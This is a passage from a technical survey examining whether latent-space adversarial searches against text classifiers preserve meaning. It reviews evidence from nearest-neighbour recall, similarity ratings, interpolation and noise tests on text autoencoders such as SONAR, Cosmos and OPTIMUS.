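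In *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, Wang (2026) shows that a decoder can be robust to random noise but fragile to targeted moves. For four recent text autoencoders, Wang moved each code straight towards the nearest border at which the decoder would choose a different token. These moves changed between 47% and 77% of the tokens, while random moves of the same length changed almost none. The high percentages are expected, because Wang made each move just long enough to reach the border, so the contrast with random moves is more informative. In one model, the nearest border was typically 5.6 units away, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the code only about 1 unit in any particular direction.

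Wang compared a generator's actual errors with random noise and found no comparable gap for image decoders, except in an image model that has to choose from a finite set of codes. This suggests that text differs from images not only because of the scattered codes that Xu and colleagues found, but also because a text decoder must choose a single token, while a typical image decoder can blend.

### What an outward search runs into

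The 2018 search stops at the first change of label, which is likely to come with an abrupt change in the text. Suppose that 2% of the vectors in the first shell decode to unrelated sentences, and that half of these should have a different label. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, a search with 100 samples per shell will stop in the first shell 63% of the time ($1-0.99^{100}$). Δz then measures the distance to the nearest hole and provides no information about the classifier.

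A search guided by the classifier's gradient or probabilities may reach holes in the latent space sooner than random noise would, so a decoder's tolerance of random noise is weak evidence that the search will avoid them.

Low-density holes matter more for attacks that take large steps, such as S2B2-Attack. An attacker could avoid them by computing each code's negative log-likelihood and rejecting codes in sparse regions. This check would probably miss many of the abrupt changes that Li and colleagues found, because they searched so close to the codes of real sentences.

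The generator in the 2018 search partly protects against holes because it imitates the codes of real sentences. But if those codes form separate regions, as Xu and colleagues believe, a continuous generator must also produce codes in the gaps between them, and a search that moves the noise vector far enough can end up in a gap.

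## Nearest-neighbour tests: whether close codes hold similar sentences

Besides abrupt changes in the decoded text, a latent search can also lose the meaning if the encoder has placed unrelated sentences close together. A short step can then lead from one to another, even where the decoder works well. To check for this, researchers encode many real sentences and look at which ones have nearby codes.

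### Neighbour recall

For each sentence in a test set, Shen and colleagues made two lists. One held the sentence's ten nearest neighbours in text, and the other held the $k$ sentences with the nearest codes. Neighbour recall is the share of the first list that also appears in the second, averaged over all sentences:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|N_{\text{text}}\cap N_{\text{latent}}|}{|N_{\text{text}}|}$$

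They measured the distance between two sentences by normalised edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

If three of the ten text neighbours of "The food was good" are among the ten sentences with the nearest codes, its recall at $k=10$ is 30%. If four more are among the nearest 50, its recall at $k=50$ is 70%. Recall never falls as $k$ increases, so comparisons between models have to use the same $k$. If codes were scattered at random, recall on the 127,000 sentences of the Yelp test set would be about 0.008% at $k=10$ and 0.08% at $k=100$.

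On Yelp, the denoising autoencoder (DAAE) consistently had the highest recall, about 1.5 to 2 times that of the plain adversarial autoencoder (AAE). The ARAE's recall was below 1%, so Shen and colleagues left it off their graph. With ten neighbours per sentence, the latent lists for ten sentences would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 100 text neighbours. Recall this low may be well above chance, but it makes the latent space a poor basis for search.

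Training on sentences with words deleted gives the DAAE a built-in advantage when edit distance defines the neighbours. Models trained with words replaced by a marker or by random words also had higher recall than the models without denoising, but deletion worked best. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because replacement can't turn a sentence into one of a different length.

These are the five sentences with the codes nearest to "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable":

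| Plain AAE | DAAE |
|---|---|
| my cashier did not smile, barely said hello. | the manager, linda, was very very attentive and personable. |
| the service is fantastic, the food is great. | stylist brenda was very friendly, attentive and professional. |
| the employees are extremely nice and helpful. | the manager was also super nice and personable. |
| our server kaitlyn was also very attentive and pleasant. | my server alicia was so sweet and attentive. |
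| the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable. | our waitress ms. taylor was amazing and very knowledgeable. |

All five of the DAAE's neighbours praise a member of staff, but two of the AAE's are complaints, one of them about a sandwich. A search that moved from the code for the sentence about Katie to the code for the one about the cashier would change a sentiment classifier's label, but the new label would be correct because the sentiment would have changed too.

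The DAAE looks less impressive on Yahoo questions. For a question about how many gospels the Bible leaves out, four of the DAAE's five nearest neighbours also begin with "how many", including one about litres of water in the sea. The plain AAE's list has only two "how many" questions, and it includes a question about the number 40 in the Bible, which the DAAE's list lacks. Here denoising seems to have grouped sentences more by their opening words than by their subject.

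### Why the ARAE did well on its own tests

A recall below 1% is hard to reconcile with the evidence Zhao, Kim and colleagues give for the ARAE's smoothness. They compared each of 250 sentences with 100 randomly chosen sentences at most five word edits away. The average cosine similarity between the codes was quite high for the ARAE, higher than for a plain autoencoder, and rose early in training.

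Both results can be true, because the cosine test includes only sentences that are close in text. Suppose an encoder places all its codes in a narrow cone, so that sentences within five edits have an average cosine of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.90. The 0.95 looks excellent, but if just 0.1% of the other 127,000 codes are closer to a sentence's code than one of its text neighbours is, those 127 codes keep that neighbour out of the nearest 100. An encoder with averages of 0.60 and 0.10 would look worse on the cosine test but could easily have much higher recall.

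A baseline would have helped, and one follows from the total variance of the codes, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues tracked during training. Because every code has length 1, the average squared length, which is also 1, equals the squared length of the mean code plus the total variance. For two sentences drawn independently, the expected cosine is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[z^{\top}z'] = \|\mathbb{E}[z]\|^2 = 1-\text{total variance}$$

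The cosine for sentences within five edits means little until one subtracts this baseline.

Five edits are also a lot for a short sentence. Three can turn "A man is playing a guitar" into "A woman is riding a horse", so a high cosine similarity between the codes of sentences five edits apart isn't necessarily a good sign.

The word-swap test, in which the ARAE also did better (7.47 against 9.97 after four swaps), has a similar limitation. It shows that the model tolerates jumbled input, but it doesn't show where the model puts the codes of other sentences. Too much tolerance would even be harmful, since an encoder that ignored word order would be immune to swaps but would give "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" the same code.

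Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Zhao, Kim and colleagues ran these tests on SNLI sentences with 300-dimensional codes, while Shen and colleagues trained their own ARAE on Yelp with 128-dimensional codes. The ARAE is sensitive to its training settings, so the version with very low recall may not have been a good one.

### What edit distance counts as close

Neighbour recall is only as good as its list of text neighbours. Edit distance ranks three possible neighbours of "The man is walking his dog" as follows:

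| Sentence | Edits | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| The man is not walking his dog | 1 | 0.14 |
| The man is washing his car | 2 | 0.33 |
| He has taken the puppy out | 6 | 1.00 |

The sentence that negates the original ranks nearest to it, and the paraphrase ranks farthest, at the maximum possible distance. An encoder would therefore lose recall if it placed paraphrases closer to the original than negations.

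*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that edit distance is only loosely related to meaning. The rank correlation between edit distance and human ratings of similarity was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that more edits always went with a lower rating. Edit distance correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity of BERT's sentence embeddings, at −0.50. For pairs at most four edits apart, BERT's similarity was very closely correlated with edit distance, while the human ratings showed no evident link to it. These pairs matter most for neighbour recall, because a sentence's nearest text neighbours are usually only a few edits away.

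The same paper then applies a learned transformation that gives the embeddings a Gaussian distribution. The transformed embeddings agreed more with the human ratings and less with edit distance. A model's neighbour recall could therefore fall even as its distances reflect similarity in meaning more accurately.

### Agreement with human ratings

A more direct test skips edit distance and compares codes with the ratings themselves. Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *LlaMaVAE*, did this for two large sentence VAEs trained on Wikipedia. One was OPTIMUS, the model behind S2B2-Attack. The other was their own, which joins the sentence encoder Sentence-T5 to the language model LLaMA. They computed the cosine between the codes of each pair of sentences and correlated it with people's ratings in six datasets. The results for two of the datasets, the STS Benchmark and SICK-R, are below, with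 averaged word vectors (GloVe) as a baseline:

| Model | KL weight | Reconstruction BLEU | Correlation, STS Benchmark | Correlation, SICK-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMUS | 0 | 65 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| OPTIMUS | 1 | 54 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| LlaMaVAE | 0 | 83 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| LlaMaVAE | 1 | 75 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Averaged word vectors | – | – | 0.58 | 0.54 |

At full weight, the KL term cut the correlation by about half or more on both datasets and also lowered it on the other four. Both VAEs then did much worse than averaged word vectors. Reconstruction suffered far less, so the codes still held most of the wording, but the angles between them had become a poor measure of similarity in meaning. If the OPTIMUS models in S2B2-Attack were similar, Moraffah and Liu had good reason to add a separate penalty for changes of meaning.

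These correlations use cosine similarity, while latent searches usually measure Euclidean distance. The two rank pairs in the same order if all codes have the same length, since the squared distance between unit vectors is $2-2\cos$. Codes in a VAE vary in length, so Euclidean distance might give somewhat higher or lower correlations.

Dropping the KL term doesn't by itself arrange codes by meaning either. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) trained text autoencoders on reconstruction alone, starting from pretrained language models. On the STS Benchmark, the cosine similarity between their codes correlated with human ratings at only about 0.43 to 0.45, compared with 0.67 for SONAR, the autoencoder that SPARTA searches. SONAR also scored higher on the other three tests of meaning. Its training includes translation and a loss that pulls the codes of a sentence and its translation together.

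Li's main model was nevertheless much better at reproducing short texts, returning 70% of eight-token passages exactly, compared with 15% for SONAR. The comparison is a little unfair to SONAR because it works on sentences, and Li cut the passages from Wikipedia articles at a fixed length. Still, a model can clearly have either accurate reconstruction or meaningful distances without the other, as the theory of adversarial autoencoders suggests.

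OmniSONAR, the successor to SONAR, has narrowed the gap with embedding models that have no decoder. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) reports an average correlation with rated similarity, across several benchmarks, of 0.71 for SONAR and 0.82 for OmniSONAR. Three general-purpose embedding models without decoders scored between 0.83 and 0.85. OmniSONAR can decode its codes into text, so it would be an obvious choice for a new latent search.

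Even a correlation of 0.82 is weak evidence that a model's similarity scores are accurate over very short steps. The rated pairs range from unrelated sentences to near-equivalents, and a model can get a high correlation by separating the extremes. A latent search works with near-equivalents, and for these BERT's similarity followed the number of edits, while people's ratings did not.

### Paraphrases and altered copies

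Zinkovich and colleagues fixed the main flaw in neighbour recall by using known paraphrases instead of edit distance. They used 790 queries, each with up to five paraphrases. For a query with four paraphrases, they counted how many of its four nearest codes belonged to those paraphrases. SONAR's recall was comparable to that of the text encoder in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but SONAR's recall declined as sentences got longer.

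Paraphrases may be less likely to count as neighbours if their lengths differ. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one coordinate of SONAR's codes had a correlation of −0.96 with the number of tokens, while randomly chosen coordinates had an average absolute correlation of 0.20. They warn that this could make sentences with the same meaning look less similar. However, one coordinate among hundreds usually adds little to a distance, so the weaker correlations with length in all the others may together matter more.

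A code that recorded only the topic could score well on this version of recall, because the competing sentences are mostly queries about other things. The test contains no sentence that keeps nearly all the words of the original but reverses its meaning.

*xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) builds a test around such sentences. In the ordinary version, xsim, an encoder receives a sentence in another language and must find its English translation among about 1,000 candidates by comparing codes. The harder version, xsim++, adds altered copies of the English sentences to the candidates. Some copies replace an adjective with its opposite, changing "in good shape" to "in bad shape", for example. Others add or remove a negation, or change a name or a number. Matching words does not help, because the source sentence shares almost no words with its translation, and the altered copies share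 nearly all their words with the correct answer.

*Omnilingual SONAR* gives these error rates for 80 languages:

| Encoder | Ordinary candidates (xsim) | With altered copies (xsim++) |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | 3.0% |

SONAR almost never confuses two unrelated sentences, but for about one sentence in ten, a wrong candidate, usually an altered copy, ranks above the correct translation. In the development set, Chen and colleagues made about 43 altered copies of each sentence, and 88% of them replace a name. Only 4% involve opposites, negation or similar changes, so an encoder could have a low overall error rate and still handle "not" badly.

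In an ablation, *Omnilingual SONAR* reports an xsim++ error rate of 16.2% with only a contrastive loss, which pulls translations together and pushes other sentences apart. Adding a decoder trained to write the translation from the code cut it to 9.0%, while the ordinary error rate hardly changed. The decoder can't translate "bad shape" correctly unless the code records "bad", so training it preserves details that the contrastive loss alone would discard. Training against especially similar wrong answers reduced the xsim++ error rate further, to 7.1%.

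An encoder can pass this test and still be risky to search. Suppose three codes lie on a line, with a French sentence at 0, its correct English translation at 0.30 and the "bad shape" copy at 0.35. The correct translation is nearer to the French sentence than the copy is, so the encoder passes. But a search that starts from the English translation reaches the opposite meaning after a step of 0.05, while the French sentence, which means the same, is 0.30 away. To rule this out, a test would have to compare an original's distance to its altered copies with its distance to its paraphrases.

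## Displacement tests: what the decoder writes when a code is moved

Nearest-neighbour tests use only the codes of real sentences, but a latent search decodes codes that belong to no sentence. Displacement tests decode such codes too, but without a classifier. They move a code, decode it, and compare the output with the original text. Researchers have moved codes by adding a fixed vector meant to change one property, by following a straight line towards the code of another text, and by adding random noise. The direction of the move matters as much as its length.

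### Adding a vector for tense or sentiment

If a property such as tense has a consistent direction in the latent space, the same vector should change it in any sentence. Researchers estimate that vector by averaging codes:

$$v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\mathrm{enc}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathrm{enc}(x)$$

If $A$ holds positive reviews and $B$ negative ones, decoding $z+v$ should give a more positive version of the sentence with code $z$, and decoding $z-v$ a more negative one.

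Zhao, Kim and colleagues applied the idea to the ARAE, averaging the noise vectors behind generated sentences instead of the codes. To replace the main verb "sleeping" with "walking", they subtracted the average vector for sentences with the old verb and added the average for sentences with the new one. For example, "A man in a tie is sleeping and clapping on balloons" became "A man in a tie is clapping and walking dogs". They report success rates between 70% and 92% for six such changes. But they sampled 100 sentences from each moved vector and counted a success if any of them showed the change. If each sample independently had a 2% chance of showing it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 samples. A latent search usually decodes each code once, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would find the change.

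Shen and colleagues set a stricter test for their denoising autoencoder, the DAAE. They computed a tense vector from 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, and a sentiment vector in the same way from Yelp reviews. They then tried to reverse the sentiment of test sentences with steps of different lengths:

| Step | Outputs with the opposite sentiment | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
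| One sentiment vector | 36.2% | 40.9 |
| One and a half | 73.6% | 18.2 |
| Two | 91.8% | 7.3 |

Reversing an opinion requires some new words, which lowers BLEU. But even the shortest step scored well below 60, which is about the score for replacing one word in the middle of a nine-word sentence. At the longest step, hardly any of the original wording was left. Xu and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they moved a single sentiment coordinate of a VAE.

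The experiment shows that sentiment has a fairly consistent direction in this model, which is useful for rewriting reviews. The direction is awkward for attacking a sentiment classifier, because moving along it changes the correct label too. The experiment can't show whether short moves preserve meaning, because Shen and colleagues chose the direction and step lengths to change the meaning.

### Sentences on the way from one code to another

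Interpolation tests decode a series of points on the straight line between two codes:

$$z_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,z_1+\alpha\,z_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

In the VAE of Bowman and colleagues, one such path began with "i want to talk to you", continued with "i want to be with you" and "i don't want to be with you", and ended with "she didn't want to be with him". One step reverses the meaning, although the path looks smooth because every sentence is grammatical and shares most of its words with the next. The steps were long for a latent search, since a handful of them covered the whole distance between two random codes.

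Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues have scored paths like this with a measure called interpolation smoothness. If the decoded sentences are $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, it is the average over many paths of

$$\frac{\delta(s_0,s_T)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta(s_t,s_{t+1})}$$

where $\delta$ is the Word Mover's Distance, the least total distance that the words of one sentence must travel in an embedding space to become the words of the other. The ratio is 1 if the path goes directly from the first sentence to the last, and lower if it makes detours.

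A high score does not rule out abrupt changes. Suppose a decoder returns the first sentence for the first half of the path and the last sentence for the rest. The repeated sentences add nothing to the denominator, and the single jump adds exactly $\delta(s_0,s_T)$, so the path gets a perfect score. A slightly indirect path through a series of paraphrases would score lower, although it would be far more useful to a latent search. The tests for latent holes avoid this problem by measuring the largest single change.

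### Perplexity along the path

Latent diffusion models for text generate a code from random noise in many small steps, and a decoder then turns the code into text. The generated code is never exactly right, so the decoder has to handle codes that no real text has. Developers of these models therefore have a practical reason to run such tests, and they usually measure the perplexity of the text along the path rather than comparing neighbouring sentences.

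Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, tested Cosmos, an autoencoder that compresses 128 tokens into 16 vectors. Its input is the hidden states of a frozen BERT model, the vectors BERT computes for each token. During training, the decoder has to recover both these states and the tokens, even when parts of the input states or the code are missing. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder only to reproduce the tokens.

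They interpolated between 1,000 random pairs of texts, added noise to each point, removed it with a diffusion model, and decoded the result. The two autoencoders did equally well near the ends of the path. Perplexity rose towards the middle for both, but much faster for the one trained only on tokens. The diffusion model may partly explain this result, because it could have moved an unfamiliar code towards a more familiar one before the decoder received it.

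*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) removed that complication by decoding the interpolated codes directly. The test used 100 pairs of web texts, 101 points on each path and greedy decoding. The model's encoder, decoder and diffusion model are trained together, so the diffusion loss also shapes the latent space. A comparison version had the same autoencoder and reconstruction loss, but its encoder was frozen before the diffusion model was trained. The perplexity curves met at the ends of the path, where all the models reconstruct well. Between the ends, the jointly trained model's peak perplexity was about a third of the frozen version's, and its curve was also lower than that of a Cosmos-style space trained on the same data.

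This is good evidence that the jointly trained decoder writes more fluent text between codes, but perplexity does not measure whether that text is related to either end of the path. The perplexity curve would be nearly flat even if the decoder jumped from one text to the other halfway, or wrote fluent sentences unrelated to both.

Perplexity can be low even when the generated text is very repetitive. In another experiment, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues varied how much noise they added to the decoder's input during training and then generated texts from scratch. Raising the noise from 3 to 4 lowered the perplexity of these texts from 66.3 to 38.1. But the entropy of the words in each text also fell, from 4.25 to 2.19, so a text went from being about as varied as one that uses 70 words equally often to one that uses only 9 ($e^{4.25}$ and $e^{2.19}$).

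### A loss that rewards near misses

Another result from the same study is more promising for latent search. Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues trained one version of the autoencoder to predict the exact tokens and another to recover the hidden states of GPT-2, an older language model. The version trained on hidden states had a smoother interpolation curve, and its generated texts had a perplexity of 98.5, against 156.3 for the version trained on tokens. Using both losses gave 124.8.

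They suggest that the token loss forces all codes apart, while the hidden-state loss does not. Like other reconstruction losses, the token loss penalises confusing "dog" with "puppy" as much as confusing it with "race". Now suppose noise makes the codes of two equally common texts indistinguishable. Under the hidden-state loss, the best output is the average of the two texts' hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the squared error for either text is

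$$\Big\|h_1-\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\Big\|^2=\tfrac14\|h_1-h_2\|^2$$

Confusing texts with similar hidden states therefore adds little to the loss, which gives the encoder a reason to place them close together.

But GPT-2's hidden states, like ordinary word vectors, could well be similar for opposites such as "good" and "bad". The study did not test whether texts with neighbouring codes have similar meanings.

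### What lies halfway between two texts

Pathak and colleagues published the decoded midpoints themselves, taken from an autoencoder that reproduces most documents word for word. They encoded six pairs of texts, averaged the two codes in each pair, and decoded the result. These are four of the pairs, with the texts shortened:

| First text | Second text | Decoded midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A tabby cat, a cup of tea and a novel | A golden retriever, a cup of coffee and a newspaper | A "golden cat", a cup of coffee and a novel |
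| Biology students observe yeast and blame the temperature | Astronomy students observe galaxies and blame dust | Astronomy students observe galaxies and blame the temperature |
| The city should expand bike lanes, because safer streets reduce injuries | The city should remove bike lanes, because narrower roads slow emergency vehicles | The city should expand bike lanes, "because safer roads slow emergency injuries" |
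| A legal memorandum about a forged signature | A fairy tale about a child who follows a firefly | Fragments of both, such as "firefly through forged enchanted forest" |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that a decoded midpoint is usually not a meaningful average of the two texts. It often keeps the sentence structure of one or both and takes each phrase from one or the other. For instance, the midpoint between a text about expanding the bike lanes and one about removing them keeps the first text's proposal and mixes up the reasons, rather than offering a compromise. The more readable midpoints came from pairs that the researchers had written with nearly the same structure, while the pair with no shared structure produced nonsense.

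This pattern suggests that the code stores the text largely phrase by phrase, in order, although the experiment does not test that directly. Such a code would make it easier for a latent search to change one phrase without changing the others, but the new phrase might not mean the same as the old one or fit the rest of the sentence. For example, changing "students blame the temperature" to "students blame dust" produces an equally good sentence with a different meaning.

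### Adding random noise

Noise tests add an independent random number to every number in the code,

$$z'=z+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

and measure how much of the text survives as $\sigma$ grows. Pathak and colleagues compared the decoded text with what the same model wrote from the unmoved code. A word similarity of 1 means that the two texts are identical:

| Autoencoder | $\sigma=1.0$ | $\sigma=1.5$ | $\sigma=2.0$ |
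|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rank 8 | 0.9952 | 0.9337 | 0.6364 |
| Qwen, rank 16 | 0.9967 | 0.9839 | 0.8519 |
| Qwen, rank 32 | 1.0000 | 0.9975 | 0.9730 |
| Qwen, final version | 0.9994 | 0.8528 | 0.2627 |
| Gemma, final version | 0.9947 | 0.9426 | 0.5731 |

The rank determines how many of the language model's parameters the training could adjust. The final versions have an extra component and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian.

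None of the models lost more than about half a percentage point at $\sigma=1.0$. At higher noise the final Qwen model looks the most fragile of the five, partly because the final training stages reduced the standard deviation of its codes from 2.21 to 0.97. Noise of 2.0 is therefore about twice the spread of its codes, but only 0.9 times the spread of the rank-32 model's codes. When the noise is about as large as each model's spread, the final model does slightly better than the rank-32 model (0.9994 against 0.9730). Pathak and colleagues warn against comparing models whose codes differ in scale.

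In a separate test at lower noise, the final Gemma model's BLEU score was 0.995 without noise, 0.991 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.927 at $\sigma=0.5$. These scores don't fit well with the table, in which twice as much noise changed only about one word in 190. The two experiments used different measures, so we can't combine their results into one curve.

With its full training method, Cosmos reconstructs text almost perfectly at $\sigma=1$. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues found that the loss on BERT's hidden states and the random removal of individual numbers from the code contributed most to this. The removal makes the encoder store the same information in several places, so the decoder can recover it when some of the numbers are wrong.

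The model in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* gives each token its own vector. Its reconstruction accuracy was still about 92% at a noise level labelled 250 and fell more noticeably above that. In a test of single words from a sample text, the decoder gave "at" a probability of 99.96% from that word's code, and nearby codes reliably decoded to the same word.

This decline, which the paper describes as graceful, could be gradual on average even if each word changed abruptly. Suppose each word stays the same until the noise reaches that word's own threshold, then turns into an unrelated word. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the share of correct words falls in a straight line from 100% to 0 over that range, without any word becoming a synonym first.

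*DiLaDiff* comes closest to showing a gradual change of meaning. Its decoder starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over several rounds, guided by the code. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a code, kept the decoder's random choices fixed, and compared the outputs by BERTScore. Similarity fell steadily as the noise grew. They also observed informally that synonyms had replaced some words, but did not count how many of the replacements were synonyms.

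Perhaps this decoder produces synonyms because it depends less on its code. It recovers only 69.4% of the original tokens even from an unmoved code, and a comparable model without any code recovers 45.2%. Training sometimes replaces the code with pure noise, so the decoder learns to work without it. Replacing the code less often raised recovery to 92.2%, but the model then generated much worse text from scratch. A decoder that depends less on its code can reword a sentence, but it may also replace a word that matters.

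### Why tolerating noise is not preserving meaning

A diffusion model needs a decoder that ignores small errors in the code. If the intended text is "The man is walking his dog", every nearby code should decode to exactly that sentence. A latent search instead needs a decoder whose output changes gradually as the code moves away, first to "The man is walking his puppy", then perhaps to "A man is out with a puppy", and only much later to a sentence about a race.

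A decoder's safe radius is the distance a code can move before the output changes. Within that radius, every query gives the classifier the sentence it has already labelled. A large safe radius therefore means that many small steps have no effect, but we can't infer from it what the decoder writes when a step does change the output.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, leaving wide gaps between valid messages so that a receiver can repair a few wrong digits. The repair works whether or not neighbouring messages have similar meanings. Similarly, *DiLaDiff* notes that different tokens correspond to clearly distinct latent vectors, even with training that smooths the space, and that jumping from one to another typically takes a lot of noise.

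Sampling from the decoder does not supply the missing paraphrases either, at least when the code is very detailed. Pathak and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate codes for image captions. For each of 24 images, they decoded the same code five times, choosing words at random. Captions decoded from the same code differed in 1.6% of their words on average. In a typical pair, the only difference in 176 words was "toward" versus "towards". When they generated a new code for the same image, the captions differed in 83% of their words. Two captions for one image are often loose paraphrases, but they came from a generator that had access to the image, not from small moves around a code.

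### A shorter move can change more

For codes of $d$ numbers, each with a variance of 1, adding noise with $\sigma=1$ moves a code farther than interpolating halfway to an unrelated code does. The noise moves it by about $\sqrt d$. Two unrelated codes are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so their midpoint is about $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each, which is about 30% less.

In the final Qwen model, where $d$ is 229,376 and the variance is close to 1, the noise moves a code by about 480 and leaves the text almost unchanged. The midpoint between two codes is only about 340 from each, but it decodes to a single text, which cannot be almost the same as both originals. So for at least one of the two codes, moving 340 to the midpoint changes the text much more than a typical random move of 480. The same argument applies to Cosmos, with distances of about 111 for the noise and 78 for the midpoint, if the noise test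 used codes scaled to a variance of 1.

Latent distance alone therefore can't predict how much the text will change in these models. It also can't be compared between search methods. A search that follows a gradient can reach a border at a much shorter distance than one that samples in random directions, so the same classifier could have a very different Δz under each.

The decoder may also turn a moved code $\tilde z$ into a sentence $\tilde x$ whose own code is quite different from $\tilde z$. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues measured this gap for codes from a diffusion model. For the autoencoder trained only on tokens, the mean squared difference was 0.721, and each part of the Cosmos method reduced it. If that figure is an average over the coordinates of codes scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared difference between two unrelated codes would be about 2. The gap would then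 be about 60% of the distance between unrelated codes ($\sqrt{0.721/2}$).

For a latent search, this means that Δz can badly understate how far apart the encoder itself places the two sentences. Suppose the search moves a code by 0.2, just across a border, and the decoder writes a new sentence whose own code is 5 units away. The reported distance is 0.2. Encoding the new sentence and reporting

$$\big\|\mathrm{enc}(\tilde x)-\mathrm{enc}(x)\big\|$$

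as well would take one more pass through the encoder, and a large difference between the two distances would show that the search had crossed a border into a distant sentence's cell. The second distance is still only as meaningful as the encoder's arrangement of sentences, which neighbour recall and ratings of similarity have to test separately.

### One vector or many

The diffusion models and the language-model autoencoders store a text in many vectors, while the 2018 search moves a single one. This changes what a given distance means:

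| Model | Vectors for one text | Numbers in total | Average change per number in a move of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 search | 1 noise vector | 100 | 0.100 |
| *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, 512 tokens | 512 | 8,192 | 0.011 |
| Cosmos, 128 tokens | 16 | 12,288 | 0.009 |
| Jointly trained diffusion model, 128 tokens | 128 | 98,304 | 0.003 |
| Qwen autoencoder, up to 1,024 tokens | 256 | 229,376 | 0.002 |

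The last column gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate for a move of length 1, which is $1/\sqrt d$. A move of this length is noticeable in the 2018 system but tiny in the Qwen model if it is spread evenly over the code. In models with one vector per token, the total distance also grows with the length of the text, even if each token's vector moves by the same amount.

A single distance for the whole text also does not show where the change occurred. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* represents each token with 16 numbers. If these have a variance of 1, replacing one word's vector with that of an unrelated word moves the code about $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.06 to all 512 tokens moves it about as far. The noise would probably leave the text unchanged, while the replacement could turn "good" into "bad". For latent search in these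 models, limiting how far each vector may move would be better than limiting the total distance, but the meaning of the decoded text would still need to be checked.
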